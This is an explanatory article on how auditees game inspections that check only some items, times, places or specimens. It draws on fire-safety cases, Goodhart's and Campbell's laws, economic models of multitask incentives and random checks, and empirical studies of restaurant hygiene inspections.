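# Gaming of Compliance Audits That Check Only Visible or Tested Items

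## What an inspection covers and what it leaves out

Gaming a compliance audit means improving the result of an inspection without a matching improvement in what the inspection is meant to protect. This is possible because an inspector checks only some of what a rule requires, and only at certain times, in certain places and on certain specimens. A person or firm can therefore comply where the inspector looks and leave defects elsewhere. Regulators and researchers have found the problem in food hygiene, trucking, pollution control, factory safety and product testing, and more recently in audits of software and artificial intelligence. A misleading pass can also occur without dishonesty, because people put their effort where the checks are and checklist writers do not know of every hazard.

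### A fire inspection

A fire inspector who visits a shop or a bar often carries a checklist. The *Inspection Checklist* (2025) from Montgomery County, Maryland, has yes-or-no questions about whether the address numbers are at least six inches high, whether there is too much combustible material for the space, and whether the exits are clear and the emergency lighting adequate. The *Pre-Fire Inspection Checklist* from the Town of Eaton, New York, covers similar items, including four-inch address numbers, lit exit signs and a minimum rating for extinguishers. Officials in both places warn owners that the lists are partial, covering only the most common items in Montgomery County and the most common violations in Eaton.

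A building can satisfy every line of an inspection checklist and still be dangerous. The U.S. Fire Administration gives the example of a fire-resistant floor in which a worker has punched a big hole for a pipe. Smoke and flame can pass through the hole, which may be hidden once construction is finished.

The Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island, burned on 20 February 2003 after a band's pyrotechnics ignited polyurethane foam on the walls around the stage. One hundred people died. NIST, the US government's standards institute, later rebuilt the stage area in a laboratory, and conditions at head height in the middle of the room became lethal in less than 90 seconds. A walk-through with a checklist deals poorly with several of the features that NIST blamed. The club had no sprinklers, and even the model codes of 2003 (templates that states and towns adopt as law) would not have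 required them in an existing building. In NIST's experiment, sprinklers kept the room survivable for the whole test of more than five minutes. The main entrance had double doors on the street, but a single door inside the vestibule limited how fast the crowd could leave. A sample of foam without fire retardant caught fire in under 15 seconds, while a treated sample did not ignite. Exposed foam was already inconsistent with the model codes, but NIST still asked for clear markings so that owners and inspectors could recognise the dangerous kind.

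In a more ordinary case, InsuranceNewsNet's *Alarm system at fire-destroyed building was up to code, city says* quoted the owner of a burned building in Anchorage, who said that it had passed inspections every year and that its age exempted it from having sprinklers. His statement is the only evidence for the yearly passes.

### Four places where a gap can lie

The person, firm or developer whose conduct or product an inspector examines is the *auditee*. A *covered item* is a requirement that the inspection actually checks. An *uncovered item* is a requirement or hazard that the inspection does not check, whether or not any rule mentions it, so the missing sprinklers in an old building count as one even though the owner broke no law. The *coverage gap* is the difference between what a rule exists to protect and what the inspection checks. It can lie in items, times, places or specimens, as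 in these invented examples:

- Items: the inspector reads the tag on the extinguisher, and nobody looks at the wiring behind the bar.
- Times: the back exit is clear on Tuesday morning, when the inspector calls, and full of beer crates on Saturday night.
- Places: the inspector walks through the kitchen and the dining room, while the solvent drums stand in a rented shed across the yard.
- Specimens: a manufacturer sends the laboratory one carefully built fire door and sells thousands of thinner ones.

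NIST worried about owners who exceed the posted occupancy limit, block an exit for an evening or switch off the sprinklers for maintenance. An inspector who comes on another day could easily miss any of these. More frequent visits would only partly help. NIST recommended instead that building codes include a safety margin, which protects people even when an inspector has missed a problem. For example, codes could set the number of exits by assuming that at least one, possibly the main entrance, will be unusable in an emergency.

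An auditee can exploit the times and specimens that an inspection leaves out much more easily if it can tell when a check is under way. *Test recognition* is the ability of an auditee, a product or an AI model to tell a test from ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could do this. A *test battery* is a fixed collection of tests whose results people take as evidence about a whole system. It creates a related problem with items, because anyone who knows which tests are in the battery also knows what it leaves out.

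### Why inspectors check only part

Inspection costs money, and cities run short of money for it. After a deadly fire in Minneapolis, the mayor, R.T. Rybak, conceded that for many years the city had left far too many buildings waiting for inspection, according to MPR News in *Apartment in deadly fire hadn't been inspected in 16 years* (2010). Fire departments ration their visits. South Metro Fire Rescue's *Code Compliance* describes a cycle based on risk, in which restaurants, bars, theatres, schools, hospitals and sites with hazardous materials get a visit every year. Departments also ration visits through an *inspection drive*, a limited period of intensified inspection, often aimed at a named item, place or group. After the Station fire, many US departments made a special effort to inspect every nightclub and bar in their area, according to Coffman's *Code Enforcement*, an article for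 the fire service. In some industries, the inspector is a *third-party auditor*, who belongs to neither the auditee nor the regulator, though the auditee often pays.

Inspections are also limited to what inspectors can see, so they can miss problems like the hole in the floor. An inspector could find it by opening the ceiling, but few owners would accept that every year, so it is better to look during construction.

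The law also limits inspections. Coffman explains that routine inspection of private homes is generally off limits in the United States and may violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Inspectors can enter a home after a complaint or when they see a hazard. If a business refuses entry, they can ask for an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant.

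Finally, a finding has to hold up if someone disputes it. An inspector can check with a ruler whether address numbers are six inches high, but whether an owner stores too much "for the space" is a matter of judgement, and an owner facing a fine can argue about it. In the Minneapolis case, MPR News noted that a renter had missed three appointments, which may have made a judge doubt the renter's claims. Inspectors also have their own reasons to avoid weak cases. Coffman describes owners who complain to the mayor, and mayors who respond by cutting the fire-prevention budget or having the inspector moved. He also repeats a view from the fire-service literature that inspections tied to permits are "the easiest to defend as technically valid".

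Risk therefore greatly influences which buildings get a visit. Once inside, inspectors are probably guided more by how easily a problem can be seen and proved, and neither is closely related to how dangerous it is. Coffman reports that fire officers disagree about whether a checklist narrows an inspector's attention to the items printed on it. Many departments have moved to more general lists because of this concern, but a general heading leaves more to the inspector's judgement and so gives an owner more to contest.

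### Three causes of a misleading pass

Suppose three bars pass their inspections and later burn because of the same flammable wall lining, which is not on the inspector's list. The first owner knew the lining was dangerous and hung a cloth over it before the visit in case the inspector asked about it. The second had doubts about the lining but broke no rule by putting off work on it and spending the year's maintenance money on exit signs, lamps and extinguishers, which were all on the list. The third did not know the lining was a hazard, and neither did the official who wrote the list.

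The first bar is a case of deliberate concealment, which is plainly *gaming*. The second owner lawfully concentrated effort on the items the inspection covered. That is gaming too if the inspection result improved without a matching gain in safety, although the owner may feel, with some justification, that a responsible person does what the inspector asks. If the money would otherwise have gone on the lining, it also involves *effort substitution*, in which greater effort on covered items reduces effort on uncovered ones. Economists have built formal models of when this happens. The third owner did not game the inspection, because the hazard was missed by a checklist drawn up in good faith.

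All three files have every box ticked, but the owners need different remedies. Surprise visits and penalties may deter the first owner. The second would respond to a longer checklist, or to one that changes from year to year without notice. Surprise visits and penalties would do nothing about the third, who needs somebody to study how wall linings burn.

Telling the cases apart takes evidence from outside the file. An *independent measurement* is a measure of the outcome that nobody uses for enforcement, so the auditee has little reason to distort it. Examples include a count of fires and a researcher's survey of buildings that has no consequences for the owners. If pass rates climb while fires stay level, something is wrong with the passes, but to find out what, the researcher has to examine what the inspections missed. A defect that is repeatedly present on Saturday night and gone during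 the official visit suggests concealment. Wall linings that grew worse after the list came into force suggest substitution, and linings that were just as bad before the list existed point to an omission.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell gave an example of why it matters so much how a measure is used. Chicago's elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and its census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had long depended on votes. Hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so there had been little reason to corrupt them.

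### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell based what is now called Campbell's law on cases like this. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example from Texarkana illustrates the damage to both the indicator and the activity it measures. Contractors there taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on a test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to specific questions on that test. The scores were no longer evidence of what the children knew, and the lessons themselves got worse.

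Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was drawing on Keith Hoskin. Goodhart's own wording is about a relationship between two things, and it fits inspections well. Tidy exits and lit signs may go together with careful management as long as owners have no special reason to attend to them. Once a licence depends on them, careless owners will attend to them too, and the inspector learns less from finding them in order.

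Neither law is precise enough to predict what a given inspection will do. Campbell held that more use of a measure brings more distortion, but he did not specify what determines whether the result is a slight bias or a worthless number. He called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and limited the claim to "at least" the American scene. Strathern's wording is more absolute and cannot be literally true of every inspection with consequences, since an owner who unlocks a fire exit only to satisfy the inspector has still unlocked it. The laws also do not cover cases in which checking one thing improves another.

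There is some evidence that checks on covered items also lead to improvements in uncovered items, or at unchecked times, an effect called *spillover*. Coffman summarises a 1978 study by the National Fire Protection Association and the Urban Institute of fires with losses above $5,000 in 17 American cities and one county. Hazards that an inspector could have seen and corrected caused only 4 to 8 per cent of the fires. Carelessness, foolish actions and mechanical failure, which inspectors could not prevent directly, caused 40 to 60 per cent. Yet places without inspection programmes had more than twice the fire rate of places with them, a much larger difference than the correction of visible hazards would explain. Where inspectors visited almost all public buildings, fires from carelessness and breakdown were also markedly fewer. The researchers suggested that the yearly visits made people more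 careful in general.

The study is old, and the cities it compared may have differed in many other ways. A city that pays for thorough inspection may also have newer buildings or a richer population. The 4 to 8 per cent is also hard to interpret, because in a city with good inspectors most visible hazards are gone before they can start a fire. Still, a twofold difference is large, and another result also suggests that inspection helps. Among the cities with inspection programmes, those that sent ordinary firefighting crews to do most of the visits had fewer fires than those that relied on specialist inspectors alone. The researchers guessed that the crews visited more buildings because there were more of them.

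## How checking some items changes effort on the others

In American cities with fire inspection, people seem to have become more careful even about hazards that no inspector could correct. The invented bar owner instead spent the year's maintenance money on exit signs and neglected the wall lining. One economic model can produce both outcomes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built it to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage when their employer could pay them by results. One example was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder or easier.

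### Two hazards and one check

The numbers in this example are invented, but the reasoning is Holmstrom and Milgrom's. A building has two hazards. The inspector checks hazard A and never looks at hazard B. The owner puts effort *a* into reducing A and effort *b* into reducing B, at a total cost of

½(a² + b²) + kab

The squared terms mean that each further bit of effort on a hazard costs more than the last. The term *kab* links the two hazards. If *k* is positive, work on A makes work on B more expensive, perhaps because the same two maintenance workers do both. If *k* is negative, work on A makes work on B cheaper. For instance, an electrician who has opened the ceiling to reach the wiring can seal the holes between floors while the ladder is still up.

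The owner has reasons to reduce both hazards even without an inspector, such as fear of a fire, the insurance premium and professional pride. Suppose this background incentive is worth 1 per unit of effort on each hazard, and inspection adds 0.5 for A. The owner keeps working on each hazard until the next bit of effort costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

a + kb = 1.5

b + ka = 1

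Before the inspection, the right-hand side of both equations is 1. The table gives the solutions for three values of *k*. Its last two columns add the efforts into a measure of safety, first weighting A and B equally and then weighting B three times as much as A.

| k | Effort on A | Effort on B | Safety, equal weights | Safety, B counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 | 1.33 → 1.67 | 2.67 → 2.33 |
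| 0 | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 2.00 → 2.50 | 4.00 → 4.50 |
| −0.5 | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 | 4.00 → 5.00 | 8.00 → 9.67 |

When *k* is 0.5, the inspection doubles the owner's effort on A and halves effort on B. This is called effort substitution. The building still becomes safer if the two hazards matter equally, but it becomes more dangerous if B matters three times as much as A. The inspection result improves by the same amount in both cases because the inspector records only A. Effort on B stays the same when *k* is zero and increases when *k* is −0.5. This increase is called spillover.

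When *k* is positive, each extra unit of effort on A reduces effort on B by *k* units. The check therefore does net harm if B matters more than 1/*k* times as much as A, which is more than twice as much when *k* is 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the same condition for the best incentive on a measured task, which in this example should be positive only if effort on A is worth more than *k* times as much as effort on B. Otherwise the inspector would do better not to check A, even if the inspector could measure it perfectly.

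Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out an extreme case, in which the worker can divide a single pool of attention in any way. If the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract in this model has no bonus. Contracts for home remodelling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that a homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder's attention away from both. They concede that another plausible explanation is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline.

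The effect of checking only hazard A depends largely on whether the owner has a reason to reduce hazards apart from the inspection. An owner with no such reason makes no effort on either hazard before the inspector comes, so checking A can only help. Shifting effort to A can do harm only where people were already doing some unchecked work for their own reasons. A conscientious firm can lose more of this work than a careless one because it was doing more to begin with.

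The example also assumes that all effort on A is real. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for activities that improve only the measurement, such as manipulating accounts. If half of the gain on A in the first row of the table were cosmetic, the real gain would be 0.33, equal to the loss on B, and the building would be no safer even with equal weights.

The value of *k* depends on how the auditee organises the work, so an inspection form does not show it and the auditee can change it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A factory could have one employee prepare for audits and another, whose pay does not depend on the audit result, look after the hazards that auditors ignore. This protects the unchecked work only if the second employee also has a separate budget.

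### Announced and random checks

A regulator that can check only some items may be able to choose whether to reveal them in advance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) showed that it sometimes should, although secrecy seems the obvious choice. Lazear's main comparison is with police who can either hide on the roads or tell drivers where they will be.

Suppose there are 100 items, the inspector can check 20 of them, and complying costs the owner 1 per item. If the owner does not know which 20 the inspector will pick, each item has a 20 per cent chance of a check. With a fine of 10 per neglected item, the expected fine for neglecting an item is 2, which is more than the cost of complying, so the owner complies with all 100. If the inspector had announced the 20 items in advance, the owner would have complied with those and ignored the other 80.

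With a fine of 3, the expected fine for neglecting an item under random checks is 0.6. Neglecting everything is now cheaper than complying, so random checks secure none of the 100 items. Announced checks still secure 20, because neglecting one of those items costs 3 for certain. In general, announcing is better when the cost of complying with an item is less than the fine but more than the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. In this example, random checks become better once the fine rises above 5. A regulator that could not raise the fine above 3 could still secure all 100 items with random checks by paying for 34 checks instead of 20.

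The example rests on strong assumptions:

- Every item costs the same to comply with and matters equally to safety.
- The owner knows the odds and the fine, and cares only about the average cost.
- A check always finds a violation, and the owner cannot fix or hide anything once the inspector arrives.
- Complying with one item does not change the cost of complying with another, so *k* is zero and there is no effort substitution of the kind in the table.

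Lazear (2004) applied the reasoning to tax audits in an earlier version of the article, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, and found a conflict of interest. Suppose a taxpayer owes 1 on each item and must pay 3, including the tax itself, for each item on which an auditor catches a false claim. If the checks are secret, the taxpayer cheats on every item and pays 60 for the 20 false claims that the auditors find. If the checks are announced, the taxpayer pays the 20 owed on the checked items and cheats undetected on the rest. An agency funded by its fines would therefore prefer secret checks in this example, even though they don't deter any cheating.

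The regulator can also announce a list longer than the number of checks. With a fine of 3, it could name 59 items and say that it will check 20 of them. Each named item then has just over a one-in-three chance of being checked and an expected fine of just over 1, so the owner complies with all 59. Lazear gives a real case of partial announcement, in which the California Highway Patrol said on television that it was singling out 250 miles of Interstate 80 to look for drunk drivers for the July 4 weekend in 2004.

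Lazear concludes that people who find compliance hard need to know what will be tested, while those who find it easy do more if they have to guess. For example, primary-school teachers tell children which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may hear only the general subject of the exam. This suggests that inspectors should tell small firms with little money to spare which items they will check, but not tell large, well-equipped firms.

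### Crackdowns on one group

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, asked how police should divide a fixed number of checks among people who look equally likely to offend. In their example, police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half of the citizens never commit a crime, and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. If the police check people at random, all 50 potential offenders offend. Now suppose that half of the citizens have brown eyes, eye colour is unrelated to crime, and the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. The brown-eyed potential offenders no longer offend, and the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter.

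A crackdown of this kind works when light checking deters almost nobody and heavy checking deters many. If the first few checks provide most of the deterrence, the police should spread checks evenly. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two levels of checking, whatever the mix of people. They also found that Lazear's scheme usually divides people too sharply, because it leaves the second group unchecked.

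Suppose half of the 100 items now cost only 0.3 each, the inspector cannot tell which, and the fine is 3. Spreading 20 checks evenly secures the 50 cheaper items. Naming 59 items and checking only those secures all 59. The inspector could instead name 42 items and check each with a probability of just over a third, while checking each of the other 58 with a probability of just over a tenth. This also takes 20 checks, and it secures about 71 items: the 42 named items and about half of the others.

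The theory requires that people know which group they are in and cannot leave it. Groups defined by eye colour would meet the second condition, but a driver may be able to take another road, and a trucker who knows the dates of an inspection campaign can stay at home. Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on motorways in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announced radar checks in advance for a stretch of road and a six-hour period but hid the machine. They argued that few drivers would avoid the checks, because they would have to take slow country roads or travel some hours earlier or later.

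The announcements reduced speeding, but not by much. On the A10 motorway, they raised a driver's chance of passing a working radar from about 0.8 to 20 per cent. The share of drivers speeding there fell by 5 to 15.5 per cent of its former level, depending on the statistical model, and on the A14 it fell by 8 to 18.7 per cent. The police also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. When their budget for tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they announced checks about five times as often but kept the intensity of each much the same. The researchers had speeding records only from times and places where a radar was operating, so they could not measure total speeding before and after the change.

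Criminologists have a different explanation of why crackdowns work, which Eeckhout and colleagues reject. They think a show of force is a bluff that leads people to overestimate the risk of being caught after the police have gone. If the criminologists are right, an inspection drive can improve behaviour after it ends, but it will lose this effect if the regulator uses it too often. In the rational model, people know the odds and go back to their old habits as soon as the checks stop.

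### Keeping the criteria uncertain

An inspector may examine everything without letting auditees know how much each item will count. As early as 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus their examiners would test. In 2004, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed something similar for English hospitals, after managers had gamed the National Health Service's published performance indicators.

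Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this helps. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier for him. There are two kinds of worker, depending on which task that is. If the pay formula is known in advance and is a weighted sum of the two results, at least one kind will concentrate on the easier task. This holds whatever the weights, and even if the employer offers a menu of several formulas.

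The employer can instead write two pay formulas, each giving more weight to a different task, and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is finished. A worker who has neglected one task then faces a large loss if the coin selects the formula that favours it. If he dislikes risk, he will work on both tasks. A worker who cares only about average pay will keep favouring the easy one.

Uncertainty also costs the employer money, because a cautious worker has to be paid more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that a published formula is better if the employer already knows the worker's preferences, if the worker is not averse enough to risk, or if the employer does not much need effort to be balanced between the tasks. Secrecy is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, so that a little uncertainty is enough to even out the effort. Unlike an employer,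 a regulator does not have to compensate a firm for the risk of a fine, but secrecy may still cause it problems, because an owner who could not have known the criteria has good grounds for appeal.

In this model, the employer can measure both tasks. If an inspector never measures a hazard, hiding the weights does not increase effort on it, because its weight is zero under either formula.

### How many checks find a defect

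So far, the question has been how checks change behaviour. Inspectors also want to know how many checks they need to discover a problem that already exists. If a share *d* of items is defective and the inspector picks one at random, the chance that it is sound is 1 − *d*. The chance that *n* independent picks are all sound is (1 − *d*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one defect is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

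If a quarter of items are defective, 17 random checks have a slightly more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one defective item. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used this calculation for a proposed audit in which outsiders question an AI developer's staff to test whether they understand research done for them by AI systems. More audits are needed when failures are rarer. By their figures, reaching 99 per cent would take 44 audits if a tenth of the projects would fail, and 90 if a twentieth would.

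The formula does not depend on the size of the population, so a small sample can reveal a problem even in a very large organisation. At a defect rate of 25 per cent, 17 checks find about four defects on average, so the auditor learns that there is a problem but not where most of the defects are. The formula also assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. If an inspector overlooks half of the defects he checks, the effective rate is 12.5 per cent, and 17 checks have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

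The most important assumption is that every item could have been picked. Suppose a plant has 1,000 components, of which 700 are on the inspector's list, and all 250 defective ones are among the other 300. A quarter of the components are defective, but *d* in the formula is the defect rate on the list, which is zero. The chance of finding a defect is then 1 − 1ⁿ, which is zero even if the inspector examines all 700 listed components.

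An auditee can benefit without moving every defect off the list. If 35 of the 250 defects remain on it, the defect rate on the list is 5 per cent, and the chance that 17 checks will find a defect drops from 99 to 58 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to times, places and specimens that the inspector never samples. Lazear's random checks have the same limit. In the example, they deterred neglect of all 100 items because all 100 were on the list, but the expected fine for neglecting an unlisted item would be zero.

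### Predictions for real inspections

These models predict different results, so a researcher with an independent measurement can often tell which one fits. If checked and unchecked work compete for the same staff or money, an inspection drive should improve checked items and make unchecked ones worse, with the most damage where standards were previously high. If one repair or one good manager serves both kinds of work, both should improve.

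Timing offers another way to test whether auditees respond only to the known odds of being checked. If they do, they should improve when an announced drive begins and relapse when it ends, and only on the named items and in the named places. Improvement that lasts after the drive would suggest either a successful bluff or a lasting repair. Where people can move, violations should turn up on the roads or days that inspectors left out, so police checkpoints are a good place to look for this effect.

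Secret and random checks should work better than announced ones where fines are high or checks are frequent, and worse where fines are low and checks are infrequent. If the serious defects are not on the list, doubling the number of checks should raise neither the detection rate nor safety, while adding the missing items to the list should raise both.

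## Restaurant hygiene inspections in the United States

American health departments normally inspect restaurants without notice, which gives cooks a reason to be careful every day, as in the theory of random checks. Surprise is harder to maintain in a casino, hotel or shopping mall with several restaurants. Once there, an inspector often checks several in one trip, and staff at the second or third may hear about it while the inspector is still at the first.

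### Several kitchens in one building

In *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, the economist Makofske (2020) used this practice to measure the effect of a short warning. The health district for Las Vegas records when each inspection starts, so he could tell which restaurant in a building was inspected first. He studied 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between January 2014 and March 2020. Every restaurant was inspected first on at least one visit and later on at least one other.

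The district gives five demerits for a critical violation, such as keeping food at an unsafe temperature, and three for a major one, such as leaving food exposed to contamination in storage. Restaurants must display their grades, and ten or fewer demerits normally earn an A. Restaurants averaged 8.4 demerits when they were inspected first and 5.7 when they were inspected later, a difference of 46 per cent. Part of the difference arose because dirtier restaurants were inspected first more often. Makofske compared each restaurant with itself, controlling for the inspector, hour and date, and found that being inspected first raised demerits by 20.82 per cent and critical violations by 30.96 per cent. The increase in critical violations is about one more for every seven inspections.

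Inspections of restaurants later in the visit began on average 84 minutes after the inspector reached the building. In that time a manager can remind the cooks to wash their hands and have the worktops cleaned, but cannot install a new refrigerator or get rid of mice. Makofske therefore separated violations that staff can fix quickly from those that they clearly cannot fix the same day. The ranges in the table are based on his standard errors.

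| Violations | Examples | Increase when inspected first | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff practices | Handwashing, food temperatures, reuse of single-use items | 26% | 5% to 46% |
| All quick fixes, including staff practices | Also unclean surfaces and badly stored food | 18% | 4% to 32% |
| Slow repairs | Plumbing, refrigeration equipment, pests | 5% | −16% to 26% |

This division helps to distinguish hiding from chance. If restaurants had been in a worse state by chance on the days they were inspected first, there would be no reason for the extra violations to be mainly ones that staff can correct in an hour. The small rise in violations that need slow repairs is also what we would expect if staff used the warning to tidy up. The pattern supports Makofske's explanation but does not prove it. The estimate in the last row is imprecise, and the true rise could be as large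 as the rise in quick fixes. He also left several violations out of both groups, such as badly stocked handwashing sinks and unlabelled food, and these make up nearly half of the additional penalised violations.

Tiredness could produce a similar pattern. Earlier research had found that inspectors cite fewer violations late in a shift, and a tired inspector might skip a temperature reading but still notice a broken sink. Makofske repeated the comparison using only later inspections that began in the first hour of the inspector's shift, and the difference hardly changed. Inspectors might also start with a restaurant they already suspect. The difference was about the same after he allowed for the restaurant's previous score, and only slightly smaller when a different inspector had done the previous inspection.

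Workers who start washing their hands because an inspector has arrived may stop after an hour or two, but the grade posted in the window is supposed to reflect the restaurant's hygiene throughout the year.

*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018), an earlier study of Los Angeles County, found a smaller effect. It used 9,545 inspections from October 2015 to March 2018 and compared days when a restaurant or food shop had the only inspection in its building with days when it was one of several inspected there. Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.27 per cent more major critical violations, the most serious category, on days with a single inspection. The county recorded only the date of each inspection, so on days with several, Makofske could not tell which establishment was inspected first and so had no warning. He had to count it with the forewarned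 ones, which makes the estimate too low. If there were always two inspections on such days, half of the establishments counted as forewarned would have had no warning, and the true difference would be roughly double. The Los Angeles study does not compare violations that are quick to fix with those that are slow to fix, so the Las Vegas study is better evidence of why the difference exists.

Inspecting each restaurant on a separate day would restore the surprise but require many more trips. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a large building together to start in different restaurants at the same time. Inspectors in Las Vegas have occasionally done this. Each additional inspector adds one surprise inspection without another trip.

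### A familiar inspector

Restaurant staff may know which inspector will come even if they do not know when. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) covers 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants from July 2003 to March 2010. In 73 per cent of these inspections, the inspector had been to the restaurant before. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27 per cent more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors. The number fell sharply on an inspector's second visit, fell slightly on later visits and rose sharply when a different inspector took over.

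Restaurants fix what an inspector finds, which may explain some of the drop after the first visit, but not why the next new inspector finds more again. Corruption is also an unlikely explanation. Only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to fines, and a separate branch set the amount, so owners had little to gain from a bribe. An owner willing to pay one would also want to do so on the first visit. Nor can the gap be explained by the state sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants, because it remained when Jin and Lee used changes caused by inspectors retiring or joining in the district, which no single restaurant could influence.

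Jin and Lee propose two other explanations. The first is effort substitution directed at one inspector's preferences. If an inspector is strict about bathrooms and lenient about food temperatures, a restaurant that expects her back will scrub the bathroom and neglect the refrigerator, and a successor who cares about temperatures will find plenty to report. The second is that inspectors may look everywhere on a first visit and afterwards concentrate on the places where they found problems before, so they gradually stop checking some items that are still on the form.

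To separate the explanations, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was from that inspector's record across all restaurants, separately for three categories of violation. Their model, in simplified form, is

log(expected violations) = β₁N + s + β₂(s − p) + other factors

Here *N* is 1 if the inspector is new to the restaurant and 0 otherwise, *s* is the current inspector's strictness, and *p* is the previous inspector's. If restaurants had adapted to the previous inspector, a stricter successor should find more violations than her own strictness predicts, so β₂ should be positive. If new inspectors simply pay more attention, they should find more violations regardless of who came before them, which β₁ measures.

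The results favour attention as the explanation. After adjusting for differences in strictness, Jin and Lee found that new inspectors reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations, depending on the category, than inspectors on a second visit. They calculate that this accounts for 48 to 67 per cent of the original gap. The evidence that restaurants adapt to an inspector's tastes is much weaker, although Jin and Lee present it as one of the two main explanations. A new inspector who was 65 per cent stricter than her predecessor found only 1.9 per cent more critical violations than her own strictness and newness would predict. There was no such effect for the category called risk factors, and she found fewer non-critical violations than predicted.

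A restaurant may learn that an inspector cares about one particular item, and broad categories could conceal some of this adaptation, so Jin and Lee checked four frequently cited items separately. New inspectors still found between 3.8 and 16.7 per cent more violations, so the attention effect may be considerably smaller for at least some items than the category figures suggest. Nobody watched the inspectors at work, and "attention" is partly a label for differences the model's other factors don't explain. However, the attention explanation fits the finding that inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18 to 27 per cent more violations than others, perhaps because they remembered their training best.

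Rotating inspectors would help with either problem. When a simulation assigned Florida's inspectors at random within each district, more than 80 per cent of inspections involved a new inspector, and detected violations rose by 11 to 18 per cent. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one raised detections at least 12 times as much as rotation did. Jin and Lee did not estimate what either reform would cost. Florida assigns inspectors to areas near their homes to reduce travel, and wider rotation would leave them less time for inspections. The simulation counts only what inspectors would report, so it does not show how much cleaner the kitchens would become.

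### Inspections by video call

In May 2020, Maricopa County, Arizona, began using pre-booked video calls to inspect kitchens serving people especially vulnerable to Covid-19, such as those in hospitals and nursing homes. Its inspectors continued to visit most other kitchens without notice. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 kitchens that switched to video with 13,660 that inspectors still visited unannounced. Only 135 of the 619 held an ordinary eating-and-drinking permit, so the results are mostly about institutional kitchens.

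An inspector watching by video may miss things that would be obvious in person, so Makofske began with five violations that inspectors check with a thermometer or chemical test strips in both kinds of inspection, such as food kept too warm or surfaces not properly sanitised. Inspectors detected 53 per cent fewer of these violations by video. The number returned to its previous level when unannounced visits resumed, which suggests that staff had corrected problems just before the video call and then let them recur.

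Nearly all of the fall appeared in a kitchen's first video inspection. The county had hoped that managers would learn from taking the readings themselves, but they could not have learned much by then. Managers in Maricopa also choose before each inspection whether to accept a published grade, and they accepted 6.6 per cent more often when the inspection was by video, presumably because they expected to do well. Part of the fall could instead have occurred because a manager who takes the readings can show the inspector the coldest refrigerator. This would also be gaming, but it would depend more on the video format than on the advance notice.

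The count of all violations fell by 39 per cent in video inspections. At the first on-site visit afterwards, it was 25 per cent higher than before the pandemic arrangements began. (Other versions of the paper give 41 and 28 per cent.) Makofske concludes that kitchens had relaxed because they no longer feared surprise inspections, and that the return of on-site visits caught them unprepared. By the second on-site visit, a count weighted by severity was close to its old level, as one would expect if staff had realised that they could again be inspected without warning.

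The rise is consistent with this account, but it could have other causes:

- Defects may have accumulated where the camera did not show them. An inspector on site would have noticed a dirty corner and ordered somebody to clean it. Without that order, the corner could stay dirty even if staff worked as hard as before.
- Inspectors may have looked harder. Many had not been inside these kitchens for about a year or more, and some may have been new to them. In Florida, a new inspector alone added 13 to 18 per cent, and Makofske did not control for who carried out each inspection.

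The five tested violations are only weak evidence against Makofske. They did not rise above their old level, although a generally careless kitchen should also have let its temperatures slip. But his estimate for them averages all later on-site visits, and first visits made up less than a third of these. If these violations had risen by a quarter on the first visit only, the average would have risen by only about 8 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

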